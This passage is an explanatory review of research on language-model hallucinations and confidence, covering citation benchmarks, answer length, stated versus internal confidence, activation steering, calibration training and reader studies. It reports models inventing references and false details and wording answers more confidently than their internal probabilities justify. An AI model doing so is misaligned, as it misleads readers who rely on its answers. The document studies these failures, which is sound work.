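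*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. The checker opens the cited sources in full, and a claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it. For programming, the checker judges whole responses instead.

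On *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60.0% of the time without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 thinking failed 53.8% of the time without web search and 38.2% with it. These figures are compatible with error rates near 1% on LongFact, because LongFact covers well-documented topics and does not require citations. Half of the research questions in *HalluHard* come from papers that have been cited only 5 to 30 times, and a true claim with the wrong source counts as a failure.

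### The arithmetic of many claims

A long answer can easily contain an error even when nearly every claim is right. If each claim is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $n$ claims in an answer are right with probability $p^n$. When $p$ is 95%, this probability is about 77% for five claims and about 36% for twenty. For all twenty to be right 95% of the time, $p$ would need to be about 99.7%.

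Real errors are not independent, because the claims in an answer share a topic and a model that knows little about that topic is likely to get several of them wrong. In the tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least frequently mentioned.

The table shows the effect of such clustering. In every row, 95% of all claims are right.

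| How errors are distributed | All 5 claims right | All 20 claims right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with every claim 95% likely to be right | 77% | 36% |
| 9 in 10 answers have claims that are 99% likely to be right, and 1 in 10 has claims that are 59% likely to be right | 86% | 74% |
| 5% of answers are entirely wrong and the rest entirely right | 95% | 95% |

When errors cluster, more answers have no errors than if errors were independent, but the answers that do have errors contain more of them. In the middle row, a twenty-claim answer on an unfamiliar topic has about eight errors.

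*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives a small real example, with 40 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM to questions about documents. Only 12 answers contained hallucinations (false or unsupported content), about 31 in total. If each tool's errors had been spread at random over its answers, about 20 answers would have had at least one.

Differences in accuracy between claims within an answer have a weaker effect in the other direction. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less often right than those near the beginning. If ten claims are each 99% likely to be right and ten are each 91% likely, the average is still 95%, but the chance that all twenty are right falls from 36% to 35%.

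The share of wrong claims can be much lower than the share of answers with an error. AIgazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, says 0.8% of the thinking version's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

### When the prompt sets the length

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for texts of about 100 to 500 words on the same subjects. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if they found no support there, against Google results. The results matched the majority judgment of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims.

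Precision fell as the texts got longer. For biographies, it was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These declines are small, but the number of errors grows much faster than the error rate. If a 100-word biography contains 15 claims and a 500-word one contains 75, then at the measured precision the short text has about 0.8 wrong claims and the long one about 7.1. About 54 of the 60 additional claims, or roughly 90%, are correct. A reader who wants to learn as much as possible may therefore prefer the long text, but someone who will copy it without checking may not.

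Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, using biographies.

The first is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. The researchers changed details such as the birth date in the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of that sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). Errors in neighbouring claims were only weakly correlated (about 0.1). That calculation subtracts each answer's average error rate, so it does not rule out clustering caused by obscure topics.

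A test with GPT-4o did not support the second explanation, that a model becomes less accurate simply because it has more text to keep track of. The model wrote 100 to 500 words about a person's early life, then 200 words about their career. Precision in the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.5% however long the first section was.

The third explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then adds less reliable details. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. The total amount of text on each part was the same in both conditions. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early and personal life.

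This supports facts exhaustion as the main cause, although the researchers could not directly observe what GPT-4o knew and tested no other model. Propagation can matter more in a conversation than within a biography. In *HalluHard*, 3–20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies.

Facts exhaustion could explain why the Qwen models' longer answers under personas scored worse on avoiding invented content, but Zhao and colleagues did not test personas.

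Answer length is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different models. On LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made far more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was only slightly higher (44.4% vs. 42.6%) and its precision was lower (28.6% vs. 38.6%). In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of Arabic questions designed to provoke errors, o3 averaged only five words per answer but made factual errors in more than 80% of its answers. Claude Opus averaged about 25 words and had an error rate of 33%.

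### Do models write more when they are unsure?

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. The reference answers had at most three words, and the researchers counted any reply longer than three tokens as verbose. Some verbose replies repeated the question or added details, while others listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes.

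The researchers scored each reply by how much of the reference answer it contained, which favours longer replies. Verbose replies still scored lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12 points overall. The researchers also estimated uncertainty in four models, using token probabilities or disagreement between repeated answers, and found that it was greater for longer replies.

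The comparison is between different questions, so it does not show that writing more made the answers worse. A hard question could cause both the extra words and the error. The result also depends on the instruction to be brief, which makes a longer reply unusual. In an ordinary chat, a long reply may only mean that the developer trained the model to include explanations.

### When brevity causes errors

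Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found with *Phare*, a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, that asking models for short answers can make the answers less accurate. Some of the benchmark's questions are based on satire and other false stories. One is which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country had such a plan, so a good answer has to reject the premise.

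Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". The request for brevity made a significant difference in 11 models, reducing their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. For example, a model that answers with only the name of a country has no room to explain that the story is satire.

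The experiment did not test that explanation directly. A correction such as "No country has such a plan" is also short, so models may instead treat a request for brevity as a request for the kind of answer the question calls for. Adding "correct any false premise" to the short prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. Models can also fail to correct a false premise when they have more room. In the paper's example of a bad answer, a model names Italy and invents a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

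The results of *Phare* and of Zhao and colleagues are compatible because the effect of a longer answer depends on the question. In a biography of a real person, where the premise is true, additional sentences bring in less reliable facts. When a question has a false premise, an additional sentence may correct it. An expert persona that lengthens answers could therefore help with misleading questions but add errors to biographies.

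Giskard reported in December 2025 that newer models were not consistently better than older ones in its hallucination tests. False premises still misled every model tested in *HalluScore* (2026). They also often produced some of the highest error rates in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which tested systems that retrieve legal documents before answering.

### Dates, figures and references

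A statement with an exact date is true in fewer circumstances than one with only the year, so it is less likely to be right unless the model knows the date. Yet the exact date can look like evidence that the writer consulted a record. In an example from Min and colleagues, Perplexity wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on "November 25th, 2023". According to Wikipedia, he became one in November 2020. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of an Indian judge correctly said that his term as chief justice began in February 2010, but its 200-word version dated his promotion to 2009.

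References look even more like evidence because they give the reader a source to check. Fan and colleagues measured how often references in answers to research questions failed, meaning that the cited work could not be found or its details were wrong. Their figures therefore include both invented and garbled references.

| Model | Claims with a failed reference | Claims whose content the source does not support |
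|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

GPT-5 without internet access had a similar error rate. It got 39% of citations wrong and fabricated or muddled about half as many as GPT-4o, according to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress. Such errors have also appeared in court filings and consultants' reports.

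Web search fixed most of the references but far fewer of the claims that cited them. With search, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had references that failed, and 51.6% were not supported by their source. A reader who checked only whether each source existed would therefore catch at most one in eight of the unsupported claims. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim cites the real SimpleQA paper but says its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

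The checker agreed with human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of judgements about content, so the content figures are less certain. Some claims may also be true but cited to the wrong source.

Claims were not much more reliable when the model gave more references. On legal questions, raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of different references from 734 to 1,073 but barely changed the failure rate (46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high).

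In a separate test with short questions, models often declined to answer when a paper or artwork was invented, but guessed more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure work to encourage a guess, but too little to make the guess reliable.

### When extra detail helps

The amount of detail in an answer is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Models wrote detailed answers to LongFact prompts, where about 99% of the best model's claims were correct, and to *HalluHard* prompts, where more than half of the claims failed when models could not search the web. How well documented the topic is and whether the model could search are better guides.

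Details in an answer are useful when someone checks them. In the football example, the analyst's reply wrongly names Virgil van Dijk but gives the right minute, the 83rd. A reader who looks up that minute in a match report will find the correct name, Wout Weghorst. A vaguer reply, such as "the Dutch defence contributed to the comeback", would have offered nothing as easy to look up.

Checking every claim is slow. The two annotators in *HalluHard* needed about ten hours for ten responses containing just over 120 claims, partly because they had to understand the academic papers first. Most readers will check only a few claims, and it makes sense to start with the ones a decision depends on.

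Because errors cluster, checking one claim also gives evidence about the others. In the middle row of the clustering table, one answer in ten is on an unfamiliar topic, where each claim has a 59% chance of being right. If a reader checks a random claim and finds it wrong, the chance that the answer is on an unfamiliar topic rises from 10% to 82%, and the expected accuracy of its other claims falls from 95% to about 66%. If the claim is right, the chance of an unfamiliar topic falls only to about 6%, so one correct claim is little reason to trust the rest.

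## Measurements of wording against the model's internal probabilities

Researchers can compare a model's wording with the probabilities the model computed for its answer. Unlike a claim-by-claim check, this comparison doesn't require an outside source to verify each claim. For example, if a model is asked who scored a goal, gives two footballers nearly equal probability, and writes "I'm certain it was van Dijk", its wording overstates its internal confidence even if van Dijk did score.

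### How researchers read internal confidence

For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually read internal confidence from the probability of the chosen option letter. Free answers are harder because a model can express the same answer in many ways. "Weghorst" and "It was Wout Weghorst" share the probability that belongs to one answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers $s$ in it, and the entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

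$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Higher entropy means lower confidence. If every sampled answer names Weghorst, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If Weghorst has 60% of the probability and van Dijk 40%, the entropy is 0.67. If five names are equally likely, it is 1.61.

Neither measure shows whether the answer is correct. A model that learned the wrong goalscorer could give van Dijk a probability near one and name him every time, giving an entropy of 0. Internal probabilities can also be far too extreme. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had to divide GPT-4o's raw scores by 4.1 to get probabilities that matched its accuracy. In a choice between two options, that correction turns 99% into about 75%.

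The probability of the chosen option and entropy can give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues compared both measures with the stated confidence of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with the probability of the chosen option in 15 of them, but in 11 it was higher where entropy suggested less confidence. The two comparisons used slightly different scores for stated confidence, which may explain part of the conflict.

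### Stated confidence in 30 open models

The main study by Zhang and colleagues covers 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of its ten tasks, including judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and answering MMLU questions, have a fixed set of answers. The models gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10 in the same reply.

The researchers averaged both kinds of confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt. These averages correlated at 0.48, which suggests a fair match. On single questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

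The figures differ because the averages mostly reflect differences between kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training, scored higher on both measures than base models without it. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero. The relevant comparison for someone reading one answer is on single questions, where the stated number was a very weak indicator of the internal one.

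A model's answers can still be unreliable when its stated confidence closely matches its internal confidence. One task asks for the humorous edit of a name, such as "the polling stones" for the Rolling Stones. The models did poorly on it, yet their stated and internal confidence matched unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both depended on how familiar the spelling looked.

The remaining two tasks call for free answers, so the researchers compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, using five answers per question. On TriviaQA, the correlation averages about 0.40 for ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models and 0.19 for their base versions. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in conversation, the instruction-tuned average is only about 0.08. The weak result of 0.135 therefore does not apply to every kind of question. Stated confidence was more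 informative on trivia questions, which resemble many that people ask chat products. Averaging stated confidence over five answers may also have removed some noise that a reader of one answer would face.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. Zhang and colleagues provided a broader comparison with open models.

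| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and internal confidence, single questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Average internal confidence | 0.57–0.60 | 0.88 |
| ECE of internal confidence | 0.13–0.14 | 0.29 |

The ranges for base models come from two prompts. The difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but the difference in the ECE of stated confidence is too large to be due to chance.

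In the lower two rows, instruction-tuned models had much higher internal confidence than base models but were not more accurate on these tasks. Their internal probabilities were about as badly calibrated as the numbers they stated. A model whose wording matched those probabilities perfectly would therefore still be overconfident, so a developer would have to correct the probabilities as well as the wording.

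The base and instruction-tuned models also received different prompts. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with middling confidence scores (5 and 6, or 4 and 5), because base models need examples to follow a format. The instruction-tuned models' system prompt described the format and included a single sample score of 2. Zhang and colleagues found that the example scores influenced the models' scores, so some of the gap in stated confidence could come from the prompts rather than from post-training.

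### Criticism, approval and irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the tone of a prompt affects stated confidence by placing short remarks before the task. The remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), approving ("You are a genius") or irrelevant ("Square circles can run faster than triangles"). They tested only three of the 30 models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the eight tasks with fixed answers.

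| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Approving, critical and nonsensical remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with internal confidence, and all six changes were statistically significant. The increases were small. Approval raised stated confidence by 0.38 points out of 10, a nonsensical remark by 0.23, and criticism by slightly less than 0.23. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adding any text at all.

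An expert persona also adds text to the prompt, and "You are a genius" is already close to a persona. A test of whether an expert persona raises stated confidence should therefore compare the persona prompt with both the original prompt and the original prompt plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

The last row shows the result of telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect the probabilities from their final layer, which computes the output. This instruction changed neither measure significantly. Models do compute these probabilities, but they may not have learned to convert them into a written number.

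### Wording as a channel that loses information

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel between the model's internal confidence and the reader. If a model reports internal probabilities of 55%, 75% and 95% all as "9 out of 10", the reader can't tell them apart. If it reports them as 8, 9 and 10, the reader can tell their order, but 8 out of 10 still overstates 55% by 25 percentage points.

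In their data, more widely spread stated scores correlated more strongly with internal confidence, so they preserved more of its order, but they also differed from it by larger amounts. These are patterns across models and tasks, and the researchers do not claim that forcing a model to vary its scores would improve them.

Even when a model's stated confidence poorly reflects its internal probabilities, it can be useful to a program that combines many answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every vote counted equally, 75.3% when votes were weighted by confidence stated on a three-level scale, and 78.3% when they were weighted by confidence scores from 0 to 10. The prompt for the equal vote did not ask for confidence, so weighting may not explain the whole gain.

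*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that models' stated confidence helped predict when they declined to answer, even after accounting for the answer probabilities. Stated confidence must therefore contain some information that those probabilities lack. The paper treats both as incomplete measures of a richer state in the model's activations, which would also explain why two measures of confidence can each be informative and still agree poorly.

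### Phrases instead of numbers

Readers mostly see confidence expressed in phrases such as "probably" or "I think" rather than in numbers. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva made an early comparison of such wording with models' internal confidence, which they measured by how consistent repeated answers were. According to a summary by Ghafouri and colleagues, models often answered decisively when their internal confidence was low, and prompting alone did not reliably fix this.

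Ghafouri and colleagues studied longer explanations by having GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. They trained a separate model on human ratings to score how assertive each explanation sounded. Assertiveness and certainty had a correlation of 0.3. The certainty scores varied widely, but the assertiveness scores clustered near the middle of the scale, which is consistent with the wording reflecting only part of the variation in certainty.

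The paper's "internal certainty" is an uncertainty score that GPT-4 stated and the researchers then rescaled to fit known results. The finding is therefore that the tone of GPT-4's explanations did not closely match the number it gave, which reveals little about token probabilities.

A second correlation in the paper is much lower, at 0.054. For that sample, GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation to sound more assertive and less assertive. The certainty score for the verdict stayed the same, so the rewriting weakened the correlation by design. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.14.

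These studies judged wording by what phrases mean to people. A model might instead use phrases in its own consistent way, for example writing "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is near 80%. A reader or a program could then learn how much confidence each phrase indicates. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models are consistent in this way, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets.

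The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence when unsure. They then sampled more answers to the same question. The model's confidence in a sentence is the share of these answers that do not contradict it. The value of a phrase is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidence of 90%, 70% and 50%, its value is 70%.

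These values were fairly stable within a dataset but less so between datasets. For GPT-5, the value of a phrase on one dataset predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of 11 percentage points. On other datasets, the error rose to 26 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 8 to 12 percentage points. In several models, the same phrase stood for higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so to interpret the phrase, a reader would need to know how hard the questions were.

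Different phrases also had similar values, although the models' confidence in single sentences ranged from almost 0 to 100%. Most models ranked the phrases in much the same order across datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did not fall for one small Qwen model.

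For most of these models, then, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from which hedge it is, even when the words differ as much in ordinary English as "possibly" and "probably" do.

Liu and Cohan also told four models, in a system prompt, that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. In earlier work, this prompt had brought wording closer to what people would expect. Here it made the values of the phrases more alike in all four models, so the phrases became less distinct in meaning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the relative spread of the values fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

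### Changing the wording from inside the model

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, report that a single direction in a model's activations controls how uncertain its wording is. The strength of activation along that direction correlated only moderately with how much the meaning varied across repeated answers.

The activations at one layer of a model form a long list of numbers, and a direction is another list of the same length. Steering means adding some multiple of that direction while the model is running:

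$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

Here $r$ is the original activations, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. A common way to find $v$ is to record activations on two sets of examples, such as confident and hesitant answers, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the first set, and a negative one pushes it towards the second.

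Ji and colleagues reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by adjusting the direction for verbal uncertainty. The average reduction was about 30% in relative terms, so if 20 answers in 100 had been false and confident, about 14 would remain. The other six could still be false, because a false answer that now includes "possibly" no longer counts as confident.

Steering shows that the direction influences the wording, because the wording changes when researchers change the activations but keep the question and the model's trained weights the same. The experiment does not show that activation along this direction normally depends on how reliable the answer is, and the moderate correlation suggests that it often does not. It also does not show that prompts change wording through this direction. Researchers could test whether an expert persona does by measuring activation along the direction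 with and without the persona on the same questions.

Ji and colleagues also found that the mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. A developer who can measure both could therefore flag answers that sound certain but change from one attempt to the next.

Steering a model along a different direction changed whether it answered at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* calculated this direction as the difference in Gemma 3 27B's average activations between 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. The paper then steered the model along this direction on 500 other multiple-choice questions, where it could decline to answer.

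| Steering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 20% | 14% | 66% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 50% | 43% | 7% |

Pushing the model towards high confidence produced many more right answers and many more wrong ones. Accuracy among answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, because most of the change came from questions the model had previously declined to answer.

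About two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving from the option to decline to the real answers. This steering changed the internal probabilities, whereas Ji and colleagues describe a feature of the wording. Researchers therefore cannot adjust "confidence" in a model's activations as if it were a single quantity.

### Training stated confidence to match correctness

The weak link between wording and correctness could result from how developers train models rather than from a limit on what models can express. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model for stating how likely its answer was to be right.

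Their reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence $q$ if the answer is right, and the logarithm of $1-q$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\,\log q + (1-p)\,\log(1-q)$$

This is highest when $q = p$. Suppose that a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
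|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.87 |

Claiming 90% gains the model a little on each right answer but loses it much more on each wrong one, so it does best by stating 60%. Under right-or-wrong grading, all three rows would earn the same score. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence would bring an infinite penalty, so the researchers keep the values just above 0% and just below 100%.

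In training, the model writes an answer and then a confidence score from 0 to 10. A program checks the answer, but the reward applies only to the score, so training does not directly encourage the model to change its answers. The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA and compared this method with other ways of estimating the model's confidence.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
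|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.316 | 0.780 | 59.6% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Its token probabilities and the agreement among its answers did much better, so the model had computed useful information that its stated confidence left out. After training, stated confidence did better than either of them, and accuracy was unchanged. Training could therefore largely correct the omission on these questions.

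The probe in the table is a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the answer is right. It was about as well calibrated as the trained model, but its estimate is separate from the answer, and readers see it only if the developer displays it.

LACIE, a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, trains a model to express confidence in ways that lead a listener to the right judgement. A second model plays the listener and interprets the cues in each answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues quote an ECE of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.72 for LACIE on TriviaQA, but they took these figures from the LACIE paper without rerunning the method, so the comparison is rough. They did test the corrected reward models of Leng and colleagues, and found ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, no real improvement on the untrained model. Leng and colleagues had reported better calibration in their own tests,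 so the benefit may depend on the task and setup.

Training on the logarithmic reward also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The AUC of their stated confidence rose from 0.56–0.68 to 0.86–0.91. Calibration improved in all four but less evenly, with final ECEs from 0.03 to 0.15.

The model trained on trivia also improved on other kinds of questions, but by less. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. A developer therefore cannot assume that the numbers will be calibrated on subjects outside the training data.

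A high AUC does not prove that a model has assessed its particular answer. In a simulation for *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a method that based its confidence only on how hard each question was reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83. Its confidence scores would help someone decide whether to trust a single reply, but not whether to choose "Weghorst" or "van Dijk", because both answers to the same question would get the same score. Most of the ten real methods the paper tested on 11 models had trouble giving different confidence to answers with different meanings.

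These results are the main evidence that a model's expressions of confidence can be informative. Small models can learn to state numbers that separate right from wrong answers well, at least on short factual questions. But Bani-Harouni and colleagues rewarded only the number, not the sentence around it, so the trained model could still write an assured account of van Dijk's goal and add "confidence: 2" at the end. They also kept their prompts neutral, so they did not test whether an expert persona would push the trained numbers back up.

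## Experiments on what readers take confidence and length to mean

Readers of a chat product see only the text of an answer, so they have to use it to judge how likely the answer is to be right. People judge each other's statements in much the same way, and psychologists studied how confidence and detail affect these judgments long before language models existed.

### Confident and detailed speakers

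Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two financial advisers who forecast whether shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, although that adviser was right no more often. The researchers call this the confidence heuristic, because listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In the late 1980s, Bell and Loftus found that detail had a similar effect on mock jurors. Witnesses who remembered trivial details were more persuasive, even when the details had little to do with the crime.

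These habits work well enough when confidence and detail come from knowledge. Someone who saw an event can usually describe it more fully than someone who didn't. A language model can describe van Dijk's imaginary goal as fully as Weghorst's real one, so detail is a weaker sign that its answer is correct.

Confidence becomes less persuasive once listeners discover a mistake. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2007), mock jurors at first found a confident witness more credible than a cautious one. When both witnesses turned out to be wrong about something, the confident one lost this advantage, because the cautious one had expressed doubt about that point. Readers of a model's answers can learn to discount its confidence in the same way only if they find out which answers were wrong.

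### Nine explanations of the same answer

Experiments with readers can measure trust or reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a choice, such as adopting a model's answer. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, in one case because it was "my only option" at 2 a.m. Researchers can also ask readers how likely an answer is to be right, then calculate AUC and ECE for the readers as they do for models.

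Steyvers and colleagues took this last approach. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, showed each 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o mini, labeled GPT-4o in most of the paper, answered short trivia questions.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

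| Model | AUC of readers' estimates | AUC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had computed useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. The gap between the models and the readers may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the paper's formula gives no credit for ties, and readers may often have given several answers the same estimate.

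Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers chose questions that ranged from low to high internal confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its full set and PaLM 2 on 50%. People used to asking chat products easier questions would expect higher accuracy. AUC does not depend on the share of right answers in this way, so the readers' low AUC is the stronger result.

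The other 179 participants saw each question once, with an answer in one of nine styles that combined three levels of certainty with three lengths, from a single statement to a full explanation. More certain wording and longer answers both raised their estimates.

The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single statements, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to correctness, so readers who relied on it learned nothing about whether an answer was right.

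Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shortcut instead of weighing the reasoning. They cite similar results for human writing, including a study in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative than shorter ones with the same content. Their participants may also have lacked the knowledge to judge the reasoning, in which case the extra text would not have helped them check it.

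### Wording that matches internal confidence

Readers respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", so a model could help them by using such phrases only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues used their existing data to estimate how much this would help.

The researchers recalculated the readers' ECE and AUC using only estimates from people who had read wording that matched GPT-3.5's internal confidence. For example, if the model's internal confidence in an answer was 30%, they kept the estimates from participants who had read it with "I am not sure" and discarded those from participants who had read "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For an answer with high internal confidence, they kept only the estimates from participants who had read "I am sure".

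With the selected wording, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models compared with the default explanations, although readers' estimates were still generally less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. The improvement makes sense because internal confidence predicted correctness fairly well on these questions, and the selected wording conveyed some of that information.

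This was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn that "I am not sure" is a useful warning, or they might tire of hedges and ignore them. Matched wording also helps only if the model's internal probabilities are well calibrated, which they were not in the instruction-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Participants did not answer more accurately when their estimates improved. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% of questions right and the model got 52%. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Selecting the matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy either.

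A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give the reader the right answer, but outside an experiment the reader can look it up or ask someone else. Matched wording could therefore be more useful in practice than these results suggest.

### Phrases that people act on

Hedges and assurances also affect what people do. In a 2024 study of hedging, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers with different opening words.

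| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Small differences in the table, such as the one between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

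People also nearly always relied on plain statements, which had neither a hedge nor an assurance. Leaving out "maybe" is therefore enough to get people to rely on an answer, even without adding "I am certain". It is also the change that human preference data would encourage most.

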